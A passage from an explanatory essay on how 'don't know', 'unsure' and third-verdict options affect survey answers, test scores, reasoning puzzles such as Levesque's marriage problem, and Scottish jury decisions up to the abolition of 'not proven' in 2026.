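The tendency to give each option an equal share of probability could still matter if people confused not knowing the result with a possible result. A fan who treated "don't know" as a third result might move towards a probability of 1/3 for each team instead of 1/2. A fan who treated it as an unlikely alternative to a home win might become more confident in the home team, as people did when they saw the tiny third shape. These predictions conflict, and an experiment on extra shapes or extra days of the week can't show which is right.

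## What a "don't know" option does in surveys and tests

A football fan who ticks "don't know" when a form asks who will win may have no idea, or may have a fairly good idea but hesitate to commit to it. Leaving out the option mixes guesses with beliefs, while including it can lose what hesitant people know. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, call these problems guessing and diffidence, and treat them as competing challenges in measuring political knowledge.

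Suppose 100 people judge a true statement. Forty know it is true, 20 think it is probably true, and 40 have no idea. If the form offers only "true" and "false", and those with no idea split evenly, 80 people tick "true". If it also offers "don't know", and everyone who is unsure chooses it, 40 people tick "true". Sixty people have some knowledge, so the first count is too high and the second too low. For the count to match, the 20 who think the statement is probably true would have to tick "true", and the 40 with no idea would have to choose "don't know".

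### Guesses that look like knowledge

Researchers can estimate how many right answers were lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. On a question with four answers, blind guessers should get three wrong for every one right, so a researcher can subtract one right answer for every three wrong ones. In a political quiz by Luskin and Bullock (2011) that discouraged "don't know" answers, people got 60.7% right. According to Shen and colleagues, correcting for guessing lowers this to 47.1%, so about 22% of the right answers would have been lucky guesses. The correction assumes that everyone who was wrong guessed at random. If a half-remembered fact led some people to the wrong answer, the correction subtracts too many right answers.

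Luskin and Bullock also considered whether "don't know" answers hide knowledge. If they did, people who chose "don't know" should do clearly better than chance when pressed to guess. In *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"*, Luskin and Bullock concluded that these answers hide very little knowledge. Shen and colleagues list several studies that agree and several that don't.

In 2017 Shen and colleagues asked Democratic and Republican supporters nine questions on topics such as Barack Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. They measured the partisan gap, which is how much more often people answered correctly when the correct answer suited their own party.

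| Version of the questions | Partisan gap |
|---|---|
| No "don't know" box, plus a remark about what some people believe | 35 points |
| No "don't know" box, no remark | 38 points |
| "Don't know" box, plus instructions not to guess | 21 points |
| The same, without background information in the question | 22 points |

The experiment introduced the box and the instructions together, so it can't show which of them reduced the gap. Right answers became less common almost only on questions where they suited the respondent's party. This fits the researchers' explanation that people who don't know the answer guess whatever suits their party. If the box had mainly stopped hesitant people who knew the facts from answering, right answers should have become less common on the other questions too.

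### How certain is "100% certain"?

Another way to separate beliefs from guesses is to ask people how sure they are. In *Misinformed about the Affordable Care Act?*, Pasek, Sood and Krosnick (2015) used people's certainty to estimate how many Americans held false beliefs about the health-care law. According to Graham, such research often finds that false beliefs are much less common than people suppose.

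A strict standard of certainty also makes knowledge look rare. In one of their surveys, Shen and colleagues had people rate every possible answer from 0 to 10. They counted people as knowing the fact only if they gave the right answer a 10 and all the others a 0. One question was about one of Donald Trump's executive orders on immigration. Among people whose party was not helped by the right answer, 79% picked it from a list, but only 6% of a similar group met the strict standard. Blind guessing can't explain the 79%, so the standard must have excluded many people who knew something.

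Still, stricter methods may be better for comparing people. Shen and colleagues correlated scores on their nine questions with education, interest in politics and political participation. The average correlation was 0.11 for the first version in the table, 0.30 for the last, and 0.35 when only completely confident answers counted. Part of this increase could be because people who follow politics are also readier to claim certainty.

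Graham tested whether people who claim to be certain mean it. In two surveys totalling 2,999 people, participants judged statements about science and COVID-19 true or false, rated their certainty from 50% to 100%, and did the same again some weeks later. Someone who first answers "false" and later answers "true" with 75% certainty is giving their original answer a 25% probability the second time.

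People who had been 100% certain of a right answer to a textbook science question later gave it an average probability of 0.96. On disputed topics, such as whether vaccines cause autism, the average was 0.93 for right answers but only 0.77 for wrong ones. People who had denied, at any level of certainty, that the world is warmer than a century ago later gave their answer an average probability of about 0.45 in one survey and 0.43 in the other, so on average they leaned slightly towards the truth the second time.

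Graham thinks many of these wrong answers are "miseducated" guesses, in which people reason from something they know to a false conclusion. One Republican in an earlier survey was 87% sure that Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that the dispute would have ended if he had. A year later, the same person was 75% sure that Obama had released it.

Because people could have learned the right answer between surveys, Graham used another survey to measure beliefs twice on the same occasion. For the second measure, participants chose between a ticket that would win money if their answer was right and tickets with fixed chances of winning. Someone who prefers the ticket for their own answer to an 8 in 10 chance, but not to a 9 in 10 chance, has a credence between 0.8 and 0.9. By this measure, people who had claimed 100% certainty in a false answer that suited their party had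 an average credence of 0.78 in that answer.

Some of the difference between right and wrong answers would arise even if only a few people were careless. Suppose 1,000 people tick "100%", 900 because they know the answer and 100 without thinking. Half of the careless people will be right by luck. Only 50 of the 950 people with right answers will then be careless, compared with all 50 of those with wrong answers. But careless people would give their first answer an average probability of only 0.5 the second time, so carelessness can't fully explain an average of 0.77.

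That average may also combine people who firmly believe a falsehood with people who don't. Graham's results therefore show that a claim of certainty is weak evidence of a firm false belief, but they don't rule out that some people hold one. Belief was most stable for the false claim that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the US public health agency. People who had been certain of it later gave it 0.86 on average.

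A short exercise made the ratings somewhat more reliable. Participants read about four imaginary people guessing the price of petrol and learned how certain each should be. Among participants who had answered wrongly, the exercise raised the correlation between their first and second ratings from 0.15 to 0.21, which is still low. Graham also notes that a "don't know" box removes blind guesses well, but that the people who still answer don't necessarily believe their answers firmly.

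### "Likely true" and "definitely true"

A form can also let people show that they lean towards an answer. In the opening example, the 20 hesitant people could tick "likely true", which would distinguish them from both those who know and those who have no idea. But a "likely" option might tempt people with no idea to guess.

In October 2018, researchers asked 1,530 Americans to judge seven textbook statements about science. Some could answer "true", "false" or "don't know". Others could answer "definitely true", "likely true", "likely false", "definitely false" or "don't know". Counting "likely" and "definitely" answers alike, people got an average of 3.85 statements right on the shorter scale and 3.86 on the longer one. The share of "don't know" answers did not differ significantly between the two scales for any statement.

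On the longer scale, 26% of people wrongly accepted that all radioactivity is man-made, compared with 19% on the shorter one, and 52% wrongly accepted that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, compared with 45%. People who paid close attention to science news also did better on the true statements when they had the longer scale. Both results could mean that the "likely true" option made some people readier to accept a statement. But the effects were small, and the researchers separated the true statements from the false ones only after seeing the first results.

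### Who ticks the box

A test with a "don't know" box can give different scores to people who know the same amount. Suppose Ann and Bob each know the answers to four of ten true/false questions and have no idea about the other six. Ann ticks "don't know" for those six and scores 4. Bob guesses on them and can expect to score 7. Without the box, both would have to guess and could expect to score 7.

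Researchers disagree about whether this explains why men tend to score higher than women on tests of political knowledge. Mondak and Anderson (2004) argued that men's greater readiness to guess accounts for part of the gap. But Shen and colleagues cite a study by Ferrín, Fraile and García-Albacete (2017) that found no difference between women and men in the tendency to answer "don't know". Graham mentions earlier research in which women were more aware of their own ignorance. If so, the "don't know" option may record a real difference in that awareness rather than in political knowledge.

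Some people may also choose "don't know" to save effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) tested this with nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often when they had less education, when they put little effort into their answers, when the question came later in the survey, and when they answered in secret instead of aloud. Leaving the option out did not make the recorded opinions less consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering it may prevent researchers from learning about opinions that people do have.

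This seems to conflict with Luskin and Bullock's conclusion because Krosnick and colleagues studied opinions, whereas Luskin and Bullock studied factual knowledge. People can often form an opinion on a new tax by thinking about it for a minute, but they can't work out which office a politician holds if they have never heard of that politician.

### Steadier answers, but mainly about facts

If people know what they don't know, an "unsure" option should make their answers more consistent. Someone who has to guess may guess differently next week, but could answer "unsure" both times. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) tested this with several kinds of statement in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, named after the US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns".

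In the first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements, then judged them again a week later. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false". The others could also answer that they weren't 100% sure either way, and the researchers urged them to do so unless they were certain.

People can change their answers in more ways when they have three options instead of two. To make the comparison fair, Hampton and colleagues checked how often people stayed on the same side of the line between "100% sure it's true" and everything else, then did the same for "100% sure it's false".

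| Kind of statement | Consistency with two answers | Consistency with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| Categories, such as "An olive is a fruit" | 82% | 81% |
| The student's own past | 88% | 86% |

Only general knowledge showed a benefit. A second experiment, with 62 students and 132 category statements, again found almost no difference (83.2% and 83.6%). Later experiments confirmed the benefit for general knowledge but found none for moral beliefs, personal ambitions, or likes and dislikes.

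Hampton and colleagues suggest that people answer these statements in different ways. A student who has never learned a fact will find nothing in memory this week or next, so "unsure" is a stable answer. But everyone knows something relevant about olives, so students have to weigh how much an olive resembles other fruit, and the result varies from day to day. Asking for certainty changes the threshold for their answer but doesn't make their judgement steadier. In the first experiment, students repeated about 80% of their "unsure" answers for general knowledge, but only about half of those for categories and their own past.

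The olive is also a borderline case, which suggests that an "unsure" box works better for missing information than for vagueness. Hampton and colleagues warn that they had no systematic way of choosing statements about people's lives and values, so the results for those topics are less certain.

### Holding back an answer

People can use an "unsure" box to avoid mistakes only if they can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Salovich, Donovan and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Can confidence help account for and redress the effects of reading inaccurate information?* Students read a 19-page story whose characters made true claims about the real world and false ones, such as that brushing your teeth causes gum disease. The students then judged statements on the same topics. They made more mistakes after reading false claims, but they were less confident in their wrong answers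 than in their right ones.

When the researchers gave 28 other students an "unsure" option, the students used it for only 7% of the statements. In a further experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 71 students to a form without the option, a form with it, or a form with it and advice to choose it unless they were very certain. The last column shows the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

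| Form | Right | Wrong | "Unsure" | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" and "false" only | 84% | 16% | none | 68 |
| With "unsure" | 77% | 14% | 9% | 63 |
| With "unsure" and advice to use it | 74% | 10% | 16% | 64 |

The option and the advice together lowered the share of wrong answers by 6 percentage points, but they also lowered the share of right answers by 10. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 10 in 16 of the answers students withheld would have been right. That is only a little better than tossing a coin, but it means that students sometimes ticked the box when they knew something about the answer. Of the answers students gave, 84% were right in the first group and 88% in the third.

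Higham, Luna and Bloomfield explain that an eyewitness with a poor memory can still give an accurate report by answering "I don't know" when their confidence is low. This works only if confidence predicts accuracy. Otherwise, withholding answers has no benefit and may do harm.

The eyewitness study *Alcohol-induced retrograde facilitation renders witnesses of crime less suggestible to misinformation* shows how withholding low-confidence answers can still leave many errors. Participants were, on average, 71% to 74% confident in their right answers and 34% to 40% confident in ordinary mistakes, so withholding could remove many of those mistakes. But their average confidence was 57% to 69% when they repeated false details that the researchers had suggested to them, so they would still report many of these.

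Confidence seems to be a useful guide when people judge news headlines. *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* found that people who were more confident in a particular judgement were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Confidence in their general ability was a less reliable sign of accuracy, and sometimes went with worse judgement.

### When a blank is worth more than an answer

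Whether to withhold an answer also depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank scores 0. If your credence in your best answer is c, you can expect c − (1 − c)L points from giving it. This is more than you would get for a blank when c is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer if your credence is above |
|---|---|
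| 0 | 0% |
| ⅓ | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |

When a test has no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can raise a score but can't lower it. The same is true when researchers count "don't know" as a wrong answer, as Shen and colleagues did. Someone who wanted the best score would ignore that option, so the researchers had to rely on their instructions to discourage guessing. If each wrong answer loses ⅓ of a point, a blind guess among four answers scores zero on average, the same as a blank, but a person who can rule out one of the four should still guess.

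With a penalty of 1, answering beats leaving a blank only when your credence in the answer is above 50%. On a true/false question, your credence in the likelier answer is always at least 50%, so a blank is never better than giving that answer. This is why the story readers' scores in the last column fell when they could answer "unsure". With a penalty of 3, however, the first group would have scored 84 − 48 = 36 and the third 74 − 30 = 44.

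These thresholds apply to people who want the highest average score. A cautious student who dislikes losing points may leave a question blank when 60% sure of the answer, while a bolder student who is equally sure answers it. The test then measures their attitudes to risk as well as their knowledge.

A test can avoid this choice by asking for credences and scoring them by the squared difference between the number stated and the outcome. If your credence is c and you state r, your expected penalty is (r − c)² + c(1 − c). Only the first term depends on r, and it is smallest when r equals c, so you do best by stating your real credence. For a credence of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 0.5 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.30. People with no idea don't have to pretend to know, and hesitant people can record what they think, but everyone has to understand the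 scale.

### The confidence at which people opt out

In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) examined how people use a "don't know" option in three experiments with 596 participants. Participants either solved word analogies with four possible answers or answered general-knowledge questions with a range of numbers. For each question, they gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. Some then had to submit the answer, while others could withdraw it by clicking a button such as "I don't know". In most groups, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, so the best confidence threshold for submitting an answer was 50%.

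The answers that people withdrew had an average confidence of 30% to 47%, depending on the group. The cutoff for withdrawing an answer could have been higher than these averages, since someone who withdrew every answer below 50% might have an average of 37% for those answers. The results are therefore consistent with people following the best policy, but don't prove that they did.

Withdrawing answers raised scores in these tests. In the general-knowledge experiment, people who could click "I don't know" did so for 41% of the questions, and only 27% of the answers they withdrew were right. They averaged 10.8 points, while those who had to submit every answer averaged −5.8.

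People respond to penalties, but not always enough. Ackerman describes an experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) that raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 10. The best confidence threshold for answering rose from 50% to 91%, but the share of answers people withheld rose only from 39% to 45%. Without knowing how their confidence was distributed across answers, we can't tell how far this fell short of the best policy.

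A clearer case comes from one of Ackerman's groups, in which 63 people started with a bonus of 60 pence, lost 4 pence for each wrong answer and gained nothing for a right one. They could have kept the full bonus by clicking "I don't know" every time, but only one person did. On average they clicked it for 23% of the questions, about twice the rate among people who could also gain from right answers.

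People were about equally confident in the answers they withdrew, however long they had spent on the question. With the analogies, though, they were less confident in the answers they submitted after a long time. They seem to have lowered their standard for submitting an answer as time passed, but not their standard for giving up.

### Confidence with and without the option

Ackerman's data are also relevant to whether having to answer makes people overconfident. Everyone rated every answer before submitting or withdrawing it, so the averages below include withdrawn answers.

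| Task and choice | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analogies:** had to submit | 75.1% | 66.2% | 8.9 points |
| **Analogies:** "I don't know" | 75.9% | 69.3% | 6.6 points |
| **Analogies:** "skip" | 73.6% | 70.6% | 3.0 points |
| **General knowledge:** had to submit | 49.9% | 45.8% | 4.1 points |
| **General knowledge:** "I don't know" | 54.1% | 48.9% | 5.2 points |
| **General knowledge:** "get help" | 55.4% | 53.8% | 1.6 points |
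| **General knowledge:** both buttons | 56.7% | 49.5% | 7.2 points |

On the analogies, neither confidence nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. On the general knowledge questions, people who had to submit every answer were the least confident on average. Those who had to submit every answer were the most overconfident on the analogies, but not on general knowledge, so there is no consistent sign that having to submit an answer inflates confidence in it.

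This experiment comes close to testing the effect of a forced choice. But everyone had to pick an answer before deciding whether to withdraw it, so the comparison only shows the effect of having to stand by that answer.

Salovich and colleagues did let students answer "unsure" straight away, and found no significant difference in confidence between their three groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 4.20 without the option and 4.34 with the option and the advice. But students did not rate their confidence when they answered "unsure", so the second average leaves out the 16% of statements they were probably least sure about. If they had rated those statements 3 on average, the group's overall average would have been 4.13, slightly below that of the students who had to choose, while an average rating of 4 would have made it 4.29, slightly above.

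## When a third answer leads people astray

A student who ticks "unsure" on a test may lose a point but hasn't claimed anything false. "Cannot be determined" is riskier because it is a claim about the question that can be wrong. Most people wrongly choose it in a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, who is looking at George. Jack is married and George is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

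### Anne is either married or not

The answer is yes. The puzzle doesn't mention whether Anne is married, but there are only two cases to check:

- If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried.
- If Anne is unmarried, Jack is a married person looking at her.

We still don't know which married person is looking at which single one, as noted in a worked solution from the University of Toronto, but we don't need to know that to answer the question.

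Preposterous Universe's *Are You a Cognitive Miser?* (2009), a blog post by the physicist Sean Carroll, cites a magazine article's figure that over 80% of people answer the puzzle with "cannot be determined". Guardian readers did a little better in 2016. Lifewire's *The Logic Question Almost Everyone Gets Wrong* reports that 27.68% of them answered "yes", 4.55% "no" and 67.77% "cannot be determined". Mental Floss' *This 'Marriage' Logic Puzzle Stumps Over 70 Percent of People* puts the number of respondents at 200,000. They had chosen to take part, many regularly read a puzzle column, and they had been warned to expect a trick, so other people might do worse.

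Calculating with "unknown" as a value gives the popular wrong answer. The question is whether at least one of these sentences is true: "Jack is married and Anne is not" and "Anne is married and George is not". The table uses the strong Kleene rules, in which "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger.

| Anne is married | Jack is married and Anne is not | Anne is married and George is not | One or the other |
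|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Once we fill in the facts about Jack and George, the whole sentence amounts to "Anne is not married, or she is". No truth table whose third value means "unknown" can get this right. The puzzle suggests that many people are ignorant of such trivial truths when the wording disguises them, although Baratgin and colleagues, who studied how people judge partly hidden chips, thought that nobody is.

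"Cannot be determined" is a plausible answer. It would be correct if George were married too, because then a married person would be looking at an unmarried one only if Anne were unmarried. The Kleene tables give ½ for both versions, so they don't distinguish the question we can answer from the one we can't.

Psychologists call working through every possibility disjunctive reasoning, and Toplak and Stanovich (2002) investigated whether it is a general skill or depends on the subject. There are at least two explanations for why people don't do it here. Carroll's post repeats the magazine's explanation that even clever people don't take the time. The Guardian column suggests that people wrongly infer that the answer must be unknown because Anne's status is unknown. Someone who makes that inference might think for a long time and still get the puzzle wrong. Both explanations lead to the same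 answer, so we can't use the percentages to tell them apart.

Removing the "cannot be determined" option wouldn't separate them either. If the Guardian readers who chose it had tossed a coin between "yes" and "no", the share answering "yes" would have risen from 28% to 62% without anyone reasoning better. Leaving the option out would also give people a hint that the answer doesn't depend on whether Anne is married. A better experiment would ask people to explain their answers and include the version in which George is married. People who had learned to work through the cases would answer "yes" to the original and "cannot be determined" to the new version, while people who had only learned to distrust "cannot be determined" would get the new version wrong.

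### Paying for news that changes nothing

People can also fail to work through the cases when they make decisions. According to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, if you would choose an option knowing that an event had happened, and would also choose it knowing that it hadn't, you should choose it when you don't know. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, found that people often violate this principle, and called the pattern the disjunction effect.

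In one of their problems, students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday. They could buy it, turn it down or pay a small fee to keep the offer open until they had their results. Many would buy the holiday if they knew they had passed, and many would if they knew they had failed. When they didn't know, many preferred to pay the fee. But someone who will buy the holiday either way doesn't need the exam result to decide, so the fee is wasted.

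Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people have a good reason to buy the holiday in both cases, but a different one in each, as a reward after a pass or a consolation after a fail. Before the results come out, neither reason clearly applies, and people are reluctant to think through what they would do in each case. Once people knew what they would choose after each outcome, they followed the sure-thing principle.

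The disjunction effect is almost the reverse of belief digitization. A student who digitized would treat the more likely result as certain and book the holiday, whereas one who shows the disjunction effect doesn't reason from either result.

Percentages from separate groups can make the effect look stronger than it is. Suppose 60 out of 100 students would buy the holiday after passing and 60 would buy it after failing. The number who would buy it either way could be anywhere from 20 to 60. If it is 20, another 40 would buy only after passing and 40 only after failing, and those 80 would have a good reason to pay for the news. To identify who is wasting the fee, researchers have to ask each person about every situation.

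Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated two of the original problems with 890 online workers and added a version that asked each person about more than one situation. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the situation makes no difference to people's choices and 1 when the two are perfectly associated.

| Problem | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
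| Paying to know (the holiday) | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Choice under risk (a gamble) | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The holiday result replicated. In the gamble, people decided whether to play a second time before or after learning the result of the first bet, and the replication's 95% confidence interval for the effect included zero. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* records the replication outcome as mixed.

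The effect was reliable in the holiday problem, which offered a third option, postponing the decision, whereas people could only accept or refuse the gamble. This fits the idea that people stop reasoning when they have a respectable alternative to deciding, but the problems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

### "Not proven" was an acquittal

Until the end of 2025, Scottish criminal courts had three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. According to the Scottish Government's *Not proven jury reforms*, both "not guilty" and "not proven" acquitted the accused, who could not face another trial for the same offence except in very limited circumstances. "Not proven" therefore decided the case, although it sounds like a way for a jury to answer "unknown". No law defined how it differed from "not guilty", and jurors received no explanation of the difference.

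The phrase "not proven" comes from an older procedure. Jackson, Curley and colleagues (2024) explain in *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* that Scottish juries stopped ruling on guilt in the early seventeenth century. Instead, they declared particular facts "proven" or "not proven", and the judge used those findings to decide guilt. Juries later went back to giving an overall verdict, but they kept "not proven" alongside "guilty" and "not guilty".

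In principle, the extra verdict should not have affected how many people juries convicted. Jurors should vote "guilty" only if the prosecution has proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. A juror who is 70% sure that the accused committed the crime should therefore acquit with or without the extra verdict, since "not proven" is only another way to acquit.

Researchers have tested this by showing different people the same mock trial and varying the verdicts they could give. We can't test it by comparing Scotland with England, because their courts differ in other ways. Scotland, for example, requires two sources of evidence for every crucial fact, a rule that affects which cases reach a jury.

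*A third verdict option* (Hope, Greene and colleagues, 2008) reported two such studies. In one, 104 people read a summary of a sexual assault trial and gave individual verdicts. In the other, 142 people in 28 small juries read about an assault, with weak, moderate or strong evidence against the accused. The number of verdicts available was related to jurors' decisions only when the evidence was moderate. That makes sense, since few people need a middle verdict when the case is clear.

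The largest experiment is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019. Its 863 jurors sat on 64 juries and broadly matched the Scottish population in age, sex, education and work. They watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial, wrote down the verdict they favoured, and then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The researchers varied the number of verdicts available, the size of the jury and the majority it needed.

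Curley and colleagues ran two further experiments. In 2019 they played two recordings of about six minutes each to 128 people, mostly students, who chose from two verdicts for one recording and three for the other. In 2022 they used a more realistic filmed trial. Jackson and colleagues combined all these results with those of three earlier mock trials by Smithson and colleagues (2007), counting only the verdicts that jurors favoured before any discussion. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

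| Mock trial | Verdicts counted | Guilty, with two verdicts available | Guilty, with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithson: murder, written | 104 | 17% | 10% |
| Smithson: civil case over a death, written | 104 | 50% | 63% |
| Smithson: murder, recorded | 48 | 25% | 8% |
| Hope: sexual assault | 104 | 61% | 52% |
| Hope: assault | 142 | 35% | 22% |
| Scottish jury research: rape | 429 | 44% | 35% |
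| Scottish jury research: assault | 434 | 32% | 20% |
| Curley 2019: one recording | 128 | 42% | 22% |
| Curley 2019: the other recording | 128 | 23% | 19% |
| Curley 2022: filmed trial | 157 | 59% | 35% |

Jurors who had the third verdict available convicted less often in every trial except the civil one, in which the defendant was a city council. Only three of the ten differences were statistically significant on their own, which explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether there was an effect. Across all the trials, 39.2% of jurors with two verdicts convicted, compared with 28.7% of those with three. After allowing for differences between the trials, Jackson and colleagues estimated that the third verdict cut the odds of a conviction by about 41% (95% confidence interval 24% to 54%). The evidence is slightly weaker than 1,778 independent verdicts would be, because 232 people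 gave a verdict in two trials.

### What "not proven" replaced

Smithson and colleagues concluded that "not proven" draws more jurors away from "not guilty" than from "guilty". The 2019 study supports this. Before deliberating, 38% of jurors with two verdicts favoured guilty and 62% not guilty. With three verdicts, 28% favoured guilty, 23% not guilty and 50% not proven. About four fifths of the "not proven" votes therefore seem to have replaced "not guilty". But according to an appendix to the Scottish Government study, the remaining fifth matters more, because "not proven" is also an acquittal and so only a move from "guilty" changes the outcome.

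This is why it would be a mistake to analyse "not proven" as if it were an "unsure" answer. Street and Kingstone left out "unsure" when they calculated how often people answered "truth". If we leave out "not proven" in the same way, 28 of the remaining 51 votes (55%) are for guilty. The third verdict would then seem to have raised support for conviction from 38% to 55%, when it actually lowered support to 28%.

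After deliberation, individual jurors with two verdicts to choose from were still more likely to favour guilty (31%) than those with three (22%). This difference did not appear in the juries' collective verdicts. Three of the 32 two-verdict juries convicted, as did four of the 32 three-verdict juries. With so few juries, the study could have detected only a very large effect on collective verdicts.

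Real juries may also behave differently. Of the 26 mock juries that acquitted with three verdicts available, 24 chose "not proven". The Scottish Government study reports that in the Scottish courts in 2017–18, "not proven" made up 17% of all acquittals and 35% of acquittals for rape and attempted rape. The researchers had made the mock trial evidence finely balanced to get jurors to discuss the verdict. Lorimer's *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* reports that the law reform group JUSTICE Scotland found the study interesting but didn't think it should be the basis for changing the system.

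### Did jurors stop thinking sooner?

The 2019 study found little sign that "not proven" gave juries a convenient compromise that spared them from discussing the evidence fully, as its opponents had argued. In the Scottish Government figures, juries with two verdicts deliberated for 46 minutes on average and those with three for 45. The extra verdict also made no difference to how many points of evidence they raised. In the study by Smithson and colleagues, jurors who chose "not proven" reported more difficulty and conflict than those who chose any other verdict, so it doesn't seem to have been an easy way out.

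The "not proven" verdict might even have helped jurors weigh the evidence. People who lean towards one decision tend to read new information as favouring it, as the entrepreneurs did when considering a business venture. Jackson and colleagues suggest that jurors who lean towards "not proven" early in a trial may be less biased towards either the prosecution or the defence. None of the mock trials tested this, and a juror could equally become biased towards finding the evidence inconclusive.

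A third answer may end reasoning early in Levesque's puzzle but not in a jury room. Someone solving the puzzle works alone and has nothing at stake, whereas jurors with three verdicts still had to agree on what would happen to the accused.

### The wording of the verdicts

If jurors discussed the evidence just as fully, something else must explain why fewer wanted to convict. Perhaps "not guilty" sounds like "innocent". In the 2019 study, jurors who chose "not guilty" when "not proven" was also available tended to believe the accused was innocent or a witness wasn't telling the truth. Those who chose "not proven" tended to think the prosecution hadn't proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, or found it hard to choose between two accounts. A juror who thinks the accused probably did it may be reluctant to call them "not guilty", and may convict on evidence that falls short of the legal standard.

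In the 2022 experiment by Curley and colleagues, an additional group of 70 jurors could choose only between "proven" and "not proven". Jackson and colleagues report that this group convicted significantly less often than jurors choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty", and about as often as jurors with all three Scottish verdicts. Convictions can therefore fall without a third answer if the wording directs attention to proof. This was only one small group, but its result is hard to explain if convictions fall simply because jurors have a middle option.

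We can't tell from the lower conviction rate which system produces better verdicts. The rate could be lower because jurors with two verdicts convict some people whose guilt hasn't been proved, or because jurors with three acquit some people despite sufficient proof. To find out, researchers would need to know whether the evidence in each trial met the standard of proof, which has no agreed numerical threshold.

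Jurors' beliefs about the accused seem to have changed less than their verdicts. The Open University's *Scotland's not proven verdict helps juries communicate their belief* reports that jurors' estimates of guilt were the same under both systems. But those jurors gave their estimates before they could choose a verdict, so the result doesn't show whether choosing one would have changed their estimates.

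Hope and colleagues found that jurors with three verdicts were more confident of having reached the correct one than jurors with two. We would expect the opposite if having fewer answers made people surer. But "not proven" is an easier verdict to be confident in, because a juror who is 70% sure that the accused is guilty can be almost certain that the prosecution hasn't proved it. The jurors' confidence in their verdicts could therefore rise without any change in how sure they were that the accused was guilty.

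### The law since January 2026

The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025), which received Royal Assent on 30 October 2025, abolished Scotland's not proven verdict from 1 January 2026. Under the part of the Act titled *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), juries and judges sitting without a jury must find the accused either guilty or not guilty. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that the change applies to jury trials in which the court had not read the charges to the jury before 1 January, and to trials without a jury in which the first witness had not been sworn in by then.

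In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), the justice secretary, Angela Constance, explained the reform by saying that "not proven" was widely misunderstood, could leave people who had reported crimes without a sense of closure, and could leave a lingering stigma on the accused. Several of the mock jurors had misunderstood the verdict, believing that the accused could face a second trial after "not proven" but not after "not guilty".

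The Act also raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of the 15 jurors to ten. If the jury has lost members, the requirement is ten out of 14, nine out of 13 or eight out of 12. If too few jurors favour "guilty", the jury must return "not guilty", even if most of its members think the accused committed the crime. The law therefore still allows for undecided jurors, but they have the same effect on the verdict as jurors who favour acquittal, just as an SQL query leaves out a row whether its condition is "unknown" or "false".

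The two changes probably have opposite effects on conviction rates. The mock trials suggest that without "not proven" more jurors will favour "guilty", but the higher threshold makes their votes less likely to produce a conviction. A jury that splits nine to six for "guilty" would have convicted in 2025 but must acquit in 2026. Because both changes began on the same day, comparing conviction rates before and after that date can't isolate the effect of removing the third verdict.

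Under the Act, Scotland's most senior judge can now give researchers permission to study what real jurors say and how they vote during their deliberations, although those jurors will no longer be able to choose "not proven".
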